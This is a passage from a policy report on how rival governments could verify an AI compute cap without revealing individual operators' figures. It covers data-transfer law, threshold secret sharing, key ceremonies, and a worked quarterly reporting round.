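The condition about governments is harder to meet. There must be no evidence that authorities in the processors' countries collaborate in a way that would let them reassemble and exploit the data in violation of fundamental rights. The EDPB adds that no country's authorities should have the power to access the pieces in all the countries involved. It assumed that the processors would be companies and that governments would be the outside threat. In a compute agreement, the custodians may themselves be governments that have agreed to work together.

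A defender of the system can fairly say that the custodians cooperate only to calculate a total, since the condition concerns access to the underlying data, not cooperation in general. But the agreement would also need a procedure for opening individual figures after an alarm. If foreign governments could use that procedure on their own, the treaty itself would be evidence of collaboration. Even without such a clause, custodians whose intelligence services already exchange data would be suspected of collaborating.

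The second part of the condition can fail by accident. US law lets American authorities demand data that American providers control abroad. If the custodians in B, C and D all rented servers from American cloud companies, the US government could legally demand every share in the system. To avoid this, custodians would need to run their own machines or choose providers that answer to different governments.

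A simpler mismatch is that in the use case, the company that sent the data also gets the result back, and processors under EU law act on that company's instructions. Government custodians would take no instructions from an operator and would send the total to the recipient. Immuta's *The Technical Fix for International Data Transfers* (2023) argued about the draft version that split processing doesn't easily legitimize analysis at the receiving end, which still seems right for government custodians. The argument that the arrangement meets the EDPB's condition would be strongest if an independent EU authority held a share without which nobody could open anything, and could refuse unlawful requests.

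### EDPS v SRB

In September 2025 the EU's highest court gave operators a second argument, that the custodian may not receive personal data at all. After the Spanish bank Banco Popular failed in 2017, an EU agency, the Single Resolution Board (SRB), collected comments from former shareholders and creditors. The SRB replaced the names with codes and passed some of the comments to the auditing firm Deloitte. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) found that the SRB should have told the commenters that Deloitte would receive their data.

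According to the press release on the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), coded data aren't always personal data for everyone. If the coding really prevents a recipient from identifying anyone, the data may not be personal for that recipient. A case note in the Global Privacy Law Review, *Case C-413/23 P, EDPS v. SRB*, calls this the "relative" approach. The judgment concerned the privacy regulation for EU institutions, but Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation* notes that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which binds companies, uses identical definitions.

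A custodian with one share has a stronger argument than Deloitte had that it holds no personal data. Deloitte could read the comments, which can reveal their authors, but a single share is unreadable on its own. The argument is plausible if the custodian has no realistic way to get the other shares. It is weaker for a government that can compel the other custodians to hand over their shares, or has agreed to pool shares with them.

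The judgment helps the operator less. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that the duty to inform people depends on whether the data are personal for the collecting organization when it collects them. The operator has the full record, so it would have to tell the founder in the example about the custodians even if the share means nothing to them. The judgment also doesn't settle whether sending the share counts as transferring personal data out of the EU, since the case didn't involve exports.

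### Estonia's tax and education records

A national data-protection authority has already approved secure computation on real personal data. In a 2015 Estonian project, researchers linked 10 million tax records with 600,000 education records and analyzed them without exposing individual entries. According to the United Nations handbook on these techniques, the authority studied the system's technical and organizational controls and stated that the system processed no personal data. The handbook also says that the precedent held when the servers were in a public cloud, and that researchers in a later EU-funded project thought it could also hold under the GDPR.

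This goes further than EDPS v SRB, because the authority treated the whole calculation as free of personal data. But the ruling predates the GDPR's application, and our source for it is a handbook co-edited by Dan Bogdanov, one of the researchers who wrote up the project. The ruling also rested on a domestic system, in which the authority could examine the controls and one legal order governed the records. An Estonian inspector would find it much harder to examine a Chinese custodian's server room. The precedent is good evidence that a regulator will look at what the participants can learn, but weaker evidence that it will do so if they are rival states.

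### Four ways to get the figures across

States can change what they send out of the country, get permission to send it, change whose law governs the place it arrives, or write an exception into a treaty.

| Route | What still crosses the border | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| A custodian in each country | One masked number per round, then the total | That country's government or its custodian |
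| Prior approval | Shares, on the terms of the approval | The approving authority, at the start and at each renewal |
| Premises abroad under the sending state's law | Shares or whole figures, but only to the state's own premises | The sending state, or the country around the premises |
| Treaty exemption | Whatever the treaty lists | Any member that withdraws or fails to change its own law |

Operators give their figures to a custodian in their own country. Every pair of custodians agrees on a random number, which one adds to its figure and the other subtracts from its own. China's custodian, whose figure is 24, might add 613 for A, subtract 208 for B and add 455 for D, then send 884 abroad. When the recipient adds the four masked numbers, the random numbers cancel out, leaving the total of 109. Like a share, the 884 reveals nothing by itself, because the arithmetic wraps around at a fixed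 number.

The 884 is mathematically no safer than a share, but it is easier to defend legally because the record and all its shares stay in China, and because the other custodians could unmask the figure only by pooling numbers that would let them work it out from the total anyway. If the custodian is a public body, the government can also approve the message itself, which deals with Article 36. However, China must trust its custodian with the plain figure, and everyone else must trust that custodian not to change it. If the custodian sends nothing, the random numbers don't cancel and the round fails.

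Prior approval is the most realistic route for a trial, since it uses procedures that already exist. The operator can describe the shares, the custodians and the opening threshold in its application and get a decision on that exact arrangement. Prior approval is less suited to a permanent system because each approval expires, perhaps just when a developer is close to the cap, and a government could let it lapse without accusing anyone or formally leaving the agreement.

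The third route is to put the machine abroad in premises with legal protection like an embassy's. Estonia keeps copies of important government data in a data center in Luxembourg, under a 2017 agreement that makes the premises inviolable. Saudi Arabia published a draft law in 2025 that would allow similar arrangements for foreign states and companies. Under a compute agreement, China could run its custodian's machine in a protected room in a neutral country, next to the other states' machines. The host would promise not to enter, but it could still cut the power or break its promise. It is also unclear whether Chinese law would treat data in the room as having gone abroad. This route helps most if the states want all the machines in one building where their inspectors can watch them. Otherwise, a masked number could solve the problem without an additional diplomatic negotiation.

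A treaty exemption takes the longest to get, but states negotiating a compute cap are already writing a treaty. Existing laws allow for such an exemption to different degrees. Article 32 of the EU Data Act gives effect to foreign orders that rest on an international agreement. Article 36 of China's Data Security Law provides that the authorities will handle foreign requests under treaties or on the basis of equality and reciprocity. However, the State Council's clause letting treaty terms prevail mentions personal information, and the next article, on important data, has no such clause. China would therefore also have to settle the status of compute figures in its own law.

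For rival states, the best combination is a custodian in each country and a treaty that expressly permits the masked messages. The treaty should specify that these messages, any shares and the total are neither important data nor state secrets when members use them for the agreed purpose, and that sending them doesn't count as answering a foreign authority. It should also forbid members from classifying compute figures later to avoid reporting.

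The treaty needs a separate permission for investigations after an alarm. If investigators ask the operator in C for its figure and the logs behind it, readable records will leave the country, and the argument that shares are only random numbers will not cover them. Without that permission, China could take part in every round and still lawfully refuse to explain its figure of 24.

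## Dividing the keys among governments that distrust one another

Even if every government lets its operators' shares or encrypted figures cross the border, they still have to agree on how many custodians must act together to reveal the total. Requiring more custodians makes it harder to read figures in secret but easier to block a result.

### How many custodians it takes

Suppose any *t* of *n* custodians can open a result. Fewer than *t* learn nothing, even if they collude, and *n* − *t* + 1 can block a result by refusing, because only *t* − 1 are then left. With five custodians and a threshold of three, two colluding custodians learn nothing, and any three can block a result.

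Adi Shamir, a cryptographer, published a way to do this in 1979. It uses the fact that two points fix a straight line, three points fix a parabola, and so on. To share D's 12 units with a threshold of three, D's operator picks two random numbers, say 7 and 3, and uses them to draw a curve:

f(x) = 12 + 7x + 3x²

Custodian 1 gets f(1) = 22, and custodians 2 to 5 get 38, 60, 88 and 122. The secret is the height of the curve at x = 0, and any three custodians can work it out. For the first three, the formula is 3 × 22 − 3 × 38 + 60 = 12. Two custodians can't, because for every possible secret there is a parabola through their two points. In a real system the numbers would be much larger and would wrap around, as before. If each custodian adds up its shares from all four operators, any three can use the same method on their sums to get the total of 109.

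With *n* custodians and a threshold of *t*, the system withstands *t* − 1 colluding custodians and *n* − *t* missing ones. These numbers add up to *n* − 1, so for a fixed number of custodians, increasing protection against collusion reduces protection against refusal or loss by the same amount. Adding custodians can improve both. Seven custodians with a threshold of four withstand three colluders or three absences, if the custodians are independent of one another.

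### An election that nobody could open

A high threshold caused problems in 2025 for the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), a society of academic cryptographers. The society planned to elect three directors and four officers using Helios, an online voting system that keeps individual votes encrypted (IACR, 2025). The three members of the election committee acted as trustees, each holding part of the decryption key. According to the society's statement, which the security researcher Peter Gutmann (2025) reposted in *When your security is too secure*, all three had to take part so that no two could collude to decide the outcome or read individual votes.

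One trustee then lost his part for good. The other two parts were useless without it, so the society annulled the election and immediately started a new one. It lowered the threshold from all three parts to any two, according to Bruce Schneier's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (2025). The society also introduced a fixed procedure for handling keys, according to heise online's *WTF*, and the trustee resigned.

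Readers of Schneier's blog pointed out that any two trustees could now collude successfully, which the old rule had prevented. One reader suggested requiring three of five keys instead, which would stop any two colluding trustees and still work if two keys were lost.

States could recover from a similar loss by having operators encrypt their figures again under a new key, as long as the operators had kept their records. A state might then try to change its figure. To prevent this, the agreement could require each operator to prove cryptographically, without revealing the number, that its new encrypted figure contains the same number as the old one.

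Establishing why the key share was missing would be harder. IACR called its trustee's loss an honest mistake, but a government expecting an embarrassing total could make the same claim. Naci Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, warns that a technical failure doesn't show whether it was caused by accident or by cheating. Excusing every failure makes cheating safer, but the agreement soon collapses if states treat every failure as a violation. Cankaya wants them to agree in advance on an investigation that must conclude whether the cause was error or malice. For lost key shares, the agreement could allow a custodian one replacement within a few days and treat a second loss as a refusal.

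### Two allied pairs and a neutral body

Relying on a threshold alone assumes that all custodians are equally likely to collude, but allied governments are much more likely to cooperate with each other than with rivals. Suppose A and B are allies, C and D are allies, and the fifth custodian, N, is a neutral body such as an international secretariat. With a threshold of three, either pair of allies needs only N to reach it. If A and B win over N's staff, or break into N's computer, they can open everything, including C's 24, without C or D finding out.

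The states can prevent this by requiring one member of each pair as well as N. D's operator could split its 12 into three numbers that are all needed to recover it. With numbers that wrap around at 1,000, these might be 640, 215 and 157, which add up to 1,012 and therefore to 12. A and B each get a copy of the 640, C and D each get the 215, and N gets the 157. The copies also help catch mistakes. A and B should get the same sum for all the operators, so if they announce different sums, at least one of them is wrong.

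| Opening rule | Can one pair and N open everything? | Who can block | Lost key shares it survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any three of five | Yes | Any three custodians | Any two |
| One from each pair, and N | No | Both members of a pair, or N alone | One in each pair |
| Any four of five | No | Any two custodians | Any one |
| All five | No | Any one custodian | None |

Requiring all five gives the best protection against collusion, but D alone could then stop every result, and so could one accidentally lost key share. The pair rule is less fragile because B can take A's place if A refuses. But A and B can still block a result together, and N can block it alone.

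Unlike the pair rule, four of five gives N no veto. It still prevents A, B and N from opening anything by themselves, because any four custodians include at least one member of each pair. But A and C could block a result together, whereas under the pair rule B and D would act in their place. The pair rule is therefore better if the states expect individual governments to obstruct, and four of five is better if they doubt N. To reduce the danger of an accident at N, the states could divide N's part among three neutral institutions, any two of which could supply it.

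Any rule that lets A, B and N open the total when C and D object also lets them read the figures in secret, because both require the same key shares and the same arithmetic.

For a cap between rivals, it makes sense to give each pair a veto, since few governments would hand over figures that their rivals could open without them. The agreement then has to discourage vetoes. If A and B miss the deadline for opening the total of A's developer, the other states could presume that the developer is over the limit until A and B cooperate. The presumption should apply only when the home state's pair refuses. Otherwise C and D could trigger the presumption against A's developer by withholding their key shares.

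### Protecting a single operator's figure

Custodians who can decrypt the total can usually decrypt a single operator's figure too. The United Nations handbook distinguishes between the parties that supply data, those that perform the computation and those that receive the result. In a compute agreement, the same governments may do all three, and all of them have reasons to want to see individual figures.

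With encrypted figures, each custodian should add them up itself and check that the number it is about to decrypt is the sum before using its key share. Otherwise someone could send it D's encrypted 12 labeled as the total. This check doesn't prevent custodians from colluding to decrypt D's figure. With secret sharing, custodians can delete the separate shares once they have added them, though nobody can prove that no copy remains.

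Combining the divided key with masking would protect the states better. Each pair of states would agree on random numbers that cancel out in the total, and each state's custodian would use them to mask its figure before encrypting it. Conspirators who decrypted C's submission would see only a masked number. To unmask it without C, they would need the random numbers that C had agreed with A, B and D, and those three together could work out C's 24 from the total anyway.

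With masks, the total can't be computed unless every state submits its figure, but a total that left out a state couldn't show compliance anyway. The main drawback is that if state C refused to help after an alarm, investigators could open its figure only with the help of all three other states.

### Generating a key that nobody holds whole

If A generated the decryption key and handed out the key shares, it could keep a copy of the whole key. The custodians avoid this by generating the key together:

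1. Each custodian picks a secret random number on its own machine and calculates a matching public value from it. Working backward from the public value to the secret number isn't feasible.
2. The custodians first publish sealed commitments to their public values, then the values themselves. The combined values form the public key that operators use to encrypt their figures.
3. Each custodian divides its secret number into pieces according to the opening rule and sends every custodian its piece. It also publishes data with which the others can check that their pieces fit together.
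4. Each custodian adds up the pieces it has received, and the result is its key share.

The decryption key is the sum of the five secret numbers, but no person or machine ever calculates it. The sealed commitments stop the last custodian from waiting for the others' public values and then choosing its own so that the public key matches a decryption key it already knows. Each custodian should also prove that it knows the secret number behind its public value.

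The custodians also have to publish proofs when they decrypt a total. Each one sends out its part of the decryption with proof that it used the key share it received at the start. The others can then reject a false part and identify who sent it. These proofs show that the official decryption was correct, but they can't rule out that a group of custodians carried out another in secret.

### Machines that rivals will accept

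Cankaya assumes that a government in a high-stakes agreement won't trust any chip it didn't make and assemble at home, even after inspecting it. He also doubts that rival states would rely on the protected areas built into commercial chips, since the vendors might not be able to resist a foreign government or their own. He proposes monitoring data centers with several simple devices built from separate supply chains and comparing their results.

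Custodians have an easier task because each one needs to trust only the machine that holds its own key share. A can use an American chip and C a Chinese one, as long as both follow the same public specification and each checks the other's proofs with its own software. The states should not all use the same software library, since a flaw in it could expose every key share at once. N has no chip industry, so it could split its key share between two machines, one from each side, so that neither machine could use the share alone.

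Before reporting real compute, the states should run the whole process with invented figures. Engineers would then find most of the incompatibilities while nothing was at stake.

### The ceremonies for the internet's root key

People from many countries already share control of a signing key for the domain name system, which directs computers to internet addresses. The system's *root* lists the servers for endings such as .com and .nl, and the key lets computers check that information from the root is genuine. The IANA team at ICANN, the organization that coordinates the system, normally uses the key four times a year at ceremonies in California or Virginia.

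IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of the seven officers at a site to switch on a device that contains the signing key. The backups have a separate recovery key, which is split among seven other people, and five of them are needed to reassemble it. None of these people may be affiliated with ICANN, its subsidiary that runs the ceremonies, or Verisign, which works with ICANN on the root's keys. In November 2026 the 14 officers at the two sites came from 13 countries, according to IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives*. The seven recovery-share holders included one from China and two from the United States, and a Russian had served as an officer from 2010 to 2023.

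The lower threshold allows routine signing to continue unless five of the seven officers at a site stay away, while the higher one means that five people would have to collude to rebuild the recovery key. States could likewise use one key for totals and another, with a higher threshold, for the detailed records that investigators might need after an alarm.

But the root key is a weaker precedent for sharing power between governments than it appears from these numbers. The officers attend as individuals from the technical community, not as representatives of their states, and the whole signing key exists inside the devices in the United States. An officer's credentials only help to switch on a device. According to a mailing-list message quoted in Robert Kisteleki's reply, *Contingency plans for the next Root KSK Ceremony* (2020), the credentials stay at the site in a box that opens with two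 keys, one held by the officer and the other by the administrator. The policy also sets the same PIN, 11223344, for every smartcard.

In February 2020 a safe at one of the sites wouldn't open, and drilling through the lock took about 20 hours over two days. Then the pandemic kept the officers at home. Kim Davies, who ran the IANA services, described in *Managing the Trust Anchor of the DNS against Adversity* (2020) how four officers transferred their credentials to his staff for the April ceremony. Only seven people were in the facility, according to ICANN's *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19*, and they produced nine months of signatures instead of the usual three.

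The plan Davies had circulated in March included drilling open the officers' boxes as an alternative and noted that the sites were designed to let staff hold ceremonies alone. Sergey Myasoedov (2020) replied that using the credentials without their holders present would "shatter confidence" in the arrangement. ICANN streamed the April ceremony online and the officers followed it remotely, but the staff had everything they needed to sign.

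Rival governments would want to remove that possibility. If C's key share sat in a box in A's territory, C would have a veto only as long as A did not break into the box. Each state should therefore keep its key share on its own premises, and no machine should contain the whole key.

Misuse would also be harder to notice than with the root key. An attacker who steals a signing key has to send somebody a forged signature to exploit it, which may reveal the theft. Custodians who secretly read a compute figure don't have to send anything outside their group.

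### Renewing key shares

A spy who can't steal three key shares at once might steal one each year. To guard against this, the custodians can change all the shares without changing the key. Suppose the 12 on the earlier curve were the key. The custodians add a new random curve whose height at x = 0 is zero, such as 4x + 2x². The first three shares change from 22, 38 and 60 to 28, 54 and 90, and 3 × 28 − 3 × 54 + 90 is still 12. If the spy combines the old 22 with the new 54 and 90, the formula gives −6 instead of 12. Each custodian contributes part of the new curve, so nobody knows the whole change. Each must then delete its old share.

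Renewal doesn't help if a custodian has already lost its share without noticing. IANA makes the holders of its recovery shares prove once a year that they still have them. Compute custodians should do the same before every reporting round. A similar check just before voting began might have saved the IACR election.

Sometimes the states will need a completely new key, for instance after a suspected theft or when they change the opening rule. ICANN originally planned to replace the root key every three years, but the second replacement came eight years after the first. *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover*, by Wessels and Arends (2026), who work for Verisign and ICANN, explains some of the delays. The two organizations postponed the first replacement from 2017 to 2018 because some computers appeared not to have the new key. They also retired a key generated in 2023 because the manufacturer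 was about to stop supporting the devices that held it. They then chose another vendor and generated a new key in 2024.

ICANN switched to that key on 11 October 2026. JPRS, Japan's domain registry, reported in *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026) that the change went as planned, though ICANN was looking into reports of problems on some systems. ICANN was due to revoke the old key on 11 January 2027. A compute agreement could change keys faster, since only a limited number of operators would have to update, rather than computers all over the internet.

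A new key protects only the figures encrypted with it. Anyone with enough shares of the old key can still read the earlier figures. IANA destroys a replaced private key at the first ceremony at each site after 30 days have passed, and forbids archiving it. The states might want to keep their old key shares longer in case a developer disputed a total, but that would give spies more time to steal them. The states should set a deadline for disputes and destroy the old shares when it passes.

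### When a state leaves

If D withdraws from the agreement, it can promise to delete its key share, but the others can't check that it did, so they have to make the share useless. If any three of the five shares are enough to use the key, the remaining four governments can renew their shares without D, and D's old share can no longer be combined with theirs. If all five shares are needed, the four can't renew without D and have to generate a new key.

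The pair rule makes it more urgent to respond to a withdrawal. C and D hold copies of the same part, so if D changed sides, D, A and N could open everything without C. The remaining states would have to change all three parts at once. C would also have no ally to stand in for it, so it could block every result alone, and a single accident at C would also block every result.

The agreement should therefore let each side name a substitute in advance. IANA had 12 backup representatives in November 2026. The agreement should also require a departing state to give notice of at least one full reporting round and to keep helping open the totals during that time. Figures encrypted before the withdrawal would remain at risk if D and other custodians had kept their old key shares, which is another reason to destroy those shares early.

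### Reading the total and then quitting

Suppose decryption requires all five custodians, and they publish their parts one after another, with A last. A combines the four published parts with its own, reads the result, 109, and then announces that its computer has failed. A can warn its developer, while the other states know only that A has stopped.

Changing the order would give another custodian the same opportunity. In 1986 the computer scientist Richard Cleve proved that people exchanging messages can't toss a perfectly fair coin if half or more of them might cheat. Nobody knows the result at the start and everyone knows it at the end, so at some point one side must know more than the other. A cheat can quit then if the result looks unfavorable. More rounds of messages reduce this advantage but never remove it.

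Cleve's proof also rules out a perfectly fair way for the states to add numbers. If they had one, they could toss a fair coin by each entering 0 or 1 at random and calling an even total heads. One honest random entry would be enough to make the coin fair. But Cleve showed that such a coin toss is impossible.

His result doesn't apply if a majority of the custodians are honest. If any three of five custodians can decrypt the total, two can quit and the other three can still decrypt it. The pair rule removes this protection, because A and B can wait for everyone else's parts, read the total and then stop together. If the states want vetoes, they need another way to prevent this.

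Cryptographers have developed several ways to keep one custodian from learning the total and quitting before the others learn it. The custodians can release their parts of the key a few bits at a time, so that one who quits is never far ahead. This works poorly between rival AI powers, because the one with the most computing power could guess the remaining bits first. The custodians can instead give their parts to a neutral body that publishes them all together, but that body could read the total early or withhold it.

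A more promising method is the *time-lock puzzle*, which takes a predictable time to solve because each step depends on the one before. Each custodian puts its part into a puzzle that takes about a day to solve and proves that the part is correct. All the custodians publish their puzzles within the same hour, during which no one can read the total. Once all the puzzles are published, anyone can solve them, so a custodian can no longer gain anything by quitting. Using thousands of AI chips wouldn't solve a puzzle sooner, but a single very fast chip would solve it somewhat sooner, and the states would have to allow for that. The method avoids Cleve's limit by assuming that no computer can solve a puzzle within the hour.

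The custodians can still refuse before the hour begins, but they have to decide without knowing the total. Cryptographers have also proposed deposits that a party forfeits if it quits. Losing money alone would hardly deter a government with a leading AI developer to protect, so it would probably work better to presume that the developer is over the limit if its government quits.

### Whether governments would trust any shared key

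C could object that none of this is safe enough, because it could never confirm that the other custodians hadn't decrypted its figure. Its security services might also suspect that a rival had found or planted a weakness in the encryption. Cankaya's design takes a similar precaution by keeping confidential data inside the monitored facility even when they are encrypted.

His alternative is an inspected site, where machines examine the data and release only an agreed answer. But C would still have to trust the people and equipment there. Cankaya calls for continuous monitoring of who enters a data center and which devices they touch, and he thinks technology alone is unlikely to stop a highly capable state from tampering any time soon. An inspected site may be worth this trouble if investigators have to examine detailed logs, but it requires a lot of equipment and oversight just to add four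 numbers.

The states could also show one another their figures. They would have no key to lose, and no custodian could block the result, but C would have to trust A, B and D not to misuse its figure of 24. With a shared key, those three would see the figure only if enough custodians colluded, so a shared key would expose it no more than plain disclosure would. However, a few custodians could withhold the total from the states that wanted it.

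The objection is therefore strongest for a government whose alternative is to report nothing. If C couldn't tolerate a leak of the number 24, no threshold would reassure it, and it might ask to report only rounded figures. But if each of the four operators rounded to the nearest 5 units, the total could be off by as much as 10, enough to hide that the developer in the example is 9 units over the limit.

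## One reporting round worked through

Suppose the four states have agreed on definitions, passed the necessary laws and chosen three custodians: A's authority, B's authority and an international body. All three must take part to reveal a total. The round covers January to March 2027, when the operators supplied the developer with 42, 31, 24 and 12 units of compute. The agreed unit is 10^24 FLOP. The operators have until 15 April to submit their figures, and the custodians announce the result the next day.

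### Signing the terms

Before anyone submits a figure, the states sign a document that fixes what the custodians will calculate. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, commissioned JOCONDE, a detailed design for this kind of joint calculation, from the Estonian company Cybernetica. The specification described in *JOCONDE D4.1 System Specification and Architecture* (Tali, Kisand and colleagues, 2025) lists the participants, the input format, the deadlines, who runs the machines and who may see the result, and it includes the program's readable source code. Each participant signs an addendum containing a digital fingerprint of the specification, so nobody can change it later without the others noticing.

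JOCONDE needs a new specification for every calculation. In a compute round the program just adds four numbers, so the states could sign the specification once and change only the dates each quarter.

The specification can also include a check of the inputs before the main calculation. For D's operator, which has 4,000 H100s, it might test whether the reported figure is below 31 units, the most those chips could do in 90 days at full speed. This would catch a misplaced zero but not underreporting.

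### From four figures to one total

The arithmetic wraps around at 1,009, so 0 comes after 1,008. To split its 12, D's operator has its software pick two random numbers from 0 to 1,008, here 77 and 612. The software then chooses the last share so that all three add up to 12. That share is 332, because 77 + 612 + 332 = 1,021, which is 12 more than 1,009.

| Operator in | Figure | Share for A's authority | Share for B's authority | Share for the international body |
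|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 42 | 517 | 803 | 740 |
| B | 31 | 266 | 94 | 680 |
| C | 24 | 901 | 350 | 791 |
| D | 12 | 77 | 612 | 332 |
| Sum after wrapping | 109 | 752 | 850 | 525 |

A's authority adds the four shares it received and gets 1,761. It subtracts 1,009 and announces 752. B's authority gets 1,859 and announces 850. The international body gets 2,543, subtracts 1,009 twice and announces 525. The three announced sums add up to 2,127, and subtracting 1,009 twice leaves 109. Anyone can do this last step, so the states don't need a central computer.

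Even if A's and B's authorities pool their shares of D's figure, they have only 77 and 612, and D's figure could still be any number from 0 to 1,008, depending on the missing share. But C and D have no custodian of their own, so they depend on the international body to refuse if A and B ask for its shares.

The number at which the arithmetic wraps must be larger than any possible total. With 1,009, true totals of 109 and 1,118 would both appear as 109.

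### What each party signs and keeps

The operator signs each share and encrypts it for the custodian that will receive it. It also publishes a sealed commitment to each share, which hides the number but lets the operator prove later what it was. The custodian checks that the share matches the commitment and returns a signed receipt, which the operator can use to prove it reported on time.

With a suitable type of commitment, anyone can combine the four commitments for A's authority and check that they match 752. If A's authority announced 802 instead, to raise the total to 159, the others would notice.

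| Who | What they keep | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Full record, its shares and the values that open its commitments | Until the deadline for disputes |
| Custodian | The shares it received | Until the others have checked its sum |
| All four states | Signed terms, commitments, receipts, sums and the total | As long as the agreement lasts |

JOCONDE is stricter about deletion. It erases all inputs as soon as the calculation ends and lets each recipient download the result only once. Talviste (2025) adds in *MPC-as-a-service system for official statistics* that the system makes no backups of restricted data. This approach would suit the custodians' shares, but not the operators' own records.

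### An operator misses the deadline

Suppose D's operator has sent nothing by 15 April. Each custodian then has three signed shares instead of four. A report of zero would also have arrived as shares, so the custodians know that a report is missing.

A submission that only partly arrives is more dangerous. Suppose D's shares reach A's and B's authorities but not the international body. If the body adds what it has, it announces 193 instead of 525, and the total comes out as 786. That total is obviously wrong, but a random result between 0 and 1,008 has about a one in ten chance of being 100 or less and looking like compliance. The custodians should therefore compare receipts before any of them announces a sum.

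They could leave D out and release a partial total of 97. The states would get a number on time, but it would be below the limit. The partial total would also expose D's operator, because once the custodians released the full total of 109, anyone could subtract 97 and learn that D had reported 12.

Waiting avoids both problems but gives the developer more time to train. In JOCONDE the calculation starts only when every expected input has arrived, and if the participants cancel it, they have to start over with a new specification. To make honest delays rarer, the design lets an organization authorize several employees to submit the same data in case one is ill.

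The states could also estimate the missing figure if they had a register of the chips at each site. At full speed, D's chips could have done 31 units, bringing the total to 128. At 40% of full speed, they could have done about 12, bringing it to 109. The higher estimate gives the operator a good reason to report, since its true figure will almost always be lower, but it could also put an innocent developer over the limit. An estimate keeps D's figure no more secret than a partial total does, because anyone who knows the estimate was 31 can subtract it from 128.

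When an operator reports late, the best rule is probably to wait a week and then use the higher estimate. A week is short compared with a 90-day reporting period, and using the estimate stops the operator from delaying any longer.

### A host state blocks submission

Suppose C's operator is ready to report its 24 units, but C's government forbids it to send the shares. The custodians can't distinguish this from a late report unless somebody explains it, so the agreement should require both the operator and its government to give a reason within a few days, and should treat silence as a refusal.

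Without C, the partial total is 85. That is still useful, because the developer has broken the limit if C's operator supplied more than 15 units, and customs data on the chips sent to C might help settle whether it did. But if C's government was trying to protect the developer, it would have kept the official total well below 100.

Delay is the worst choice here, since a government that blocks a report in April can still block it in June. An estimate is harder to make for C than for D, because C may also have stopped updating the chip register. The other states might have better information from their intelligence services but be unwilling to share it. Even so, they should use a high estimate after a fixed period, so that a government doesn't gain by blocking a report. C could abuse this rule by withholding a harmless figure to hurt A's developer, so the developer should be allowed to respond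 with its invoices from C's operator.

Eurostat's *JOCONDE D1.1 Usage Scenarios and System Requirements* (2025) lets any organization that provides data end a running calculation if it detects a possible breach of the agreement. That makes sense for a statistics office protecting its citizens' records, but under a compute cap it would give every host state a veto. In the example, by contrast, C and D can no longer stop the round once they have delivered their shares, while A and B still can because they are custodians.

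### A custodian withdraws

Suppose B's authority receives its shares, then withdraws without announcing its sum, 850. Everyone can see that one of the three sums is missing. The other two, 752 and 525, add up to 268 after wrapping, but the total could still be any number from 0 to 1,008.

The states therefore have no partial total to release or to combine with an estimate for B. They could estimate the developer's total use from outside evidence, but that estimate would hardly be precise enough to prove an excess of 9 units.

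The remaining problem is delay, because the operators have to submit again, as they would after a lost key share. They submit to A's authority, the international body and a substitute for B's authority, and the commitments let the others check that no figure has changed. This might take a few days if the states have already named a substitute, but months if they still have to negotiate one. An opening threshold of two would have avoided the delay but given less protection against collusion.

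A JOCONDE participant that runs one of the machines can halt the calculation. Talviste presents this as an advantage because it gives the participant strong control over its own data. In this round, the same power lets B's authority delay a finding about another country's developer.

### A state disputes the total

Finally, suppose the custodians announce 109 and A's government objects that its developer's accounts show only 97. The commitments quickly show whether the custodians added correctly. If they did, one of the operators must have reported something that the developer's accounts don't show. D's operator can prove that it submitted 12, but establishing whether 12 was true would take an inspection after an alarm.

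Eurostat wants an independent auditor to be able to check a finished JOCONDE task using the signed terms and the logs. By then the system has erased the inputs, so the auditor could confirm that the right participants ran the right program, but not that they entered the right numbers.

If the states left out disputed figures, A could bring the total down to 97 just by disputing D's figure. If they suspended the result until the dispute was resolved, governments would object to every unwelcome total. The better choice is to treat 109 as a provisional estimate with a stated margin of error and set a deadline for resolving the dispute. The drawback is that a developer might face restrictions for some weeks because of another company's mistake.

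### What governments learn by subtraction

The United Nations handbook warns that whoever receives a result can sometimes infer the inputs. A alone learns from the total of 109 only that the other three reported 67 combined. If A and B pool their figures, they learn that C and D reported 36 combined. If A, B and C pool theirs, they learn that D reported 12.

Governments can also compare one round with the next. Suppose the developer first used D's data center this quarter, and its use elsewhere stayed the same. The total would rise from 97 to 109, and anyone who knew that D's data center had opened could guess that D supplied 12.

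A can find out more easily by ordering its own developer to hand over the invoices, so hiding the figures mainly protects B, C and D from one another. It also protects individual operators in countries that have several, because the other states can work out only that country's total.

*Differential privacy*, which the handbook suggests as a partial remedy, adds random noise to a result so that nobody can learn much about any single input. But hiding whether D reported 12 units or none would take noise of roughly 12 units or more. The developer is only 9 units over the limit, so that much noise would make the result useless for checking the limit.

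### The exact total, a range or a yes or no

The states can reduce what others learn by releasing less. The range in the table is one of several that the states fixed in advance, and all figures are in whole units.

| What the custodians release | What A learns about the other three together | What A, B and C together learn about D |
|---|---|---|
| The total is 109 | 67 | 12 |
| The total is between 101 and 120 | 59 to 78 | 4 to 23 |
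| The total is over 100 | At least 59 | At least 4 |

A yes-or-no answer reveals the least in this case, but it doesn't always. If D had reported 2 units, the total would have been 99 and the custodians would have announced that the developer was within the limit. A, B and C would then have known that D had reported between 0 and 3 units, which is almost as good as knowing the exact figure.

A government could also learn more by repeating the calculation. If A reran it with a different false figure of its own each time, it would need at most seven answers to find the others' sum, provided that sum is between 0 and 100. The custodians should therefore give one answer per round and refuse to repeat the calculation unless all the operators resubmit the same figures.

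Producing a yes or no answer also takes more work. If the custodians announced 752, 850 and 525, they would reveal the exact total, so they would have to keep these sums secret and compare the total with 100 in a further joint calculation. Custodians can add shares without exchanging messages, but the comparison requires messages and makes the program longer and harder to check.

A range is the weakest option for enforcement. A range of 91 to 110 would not show whether the developer had broken the limit, so one boundary must be at 100. Recipients would then learn whether the developer had passed the limit and roughly by how much, which helps them decide how urgently to act. If the custodians instead release the exact total only after a breach, the states can still judge whether a counting error could explain the excess.

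### Trials between statistics offices

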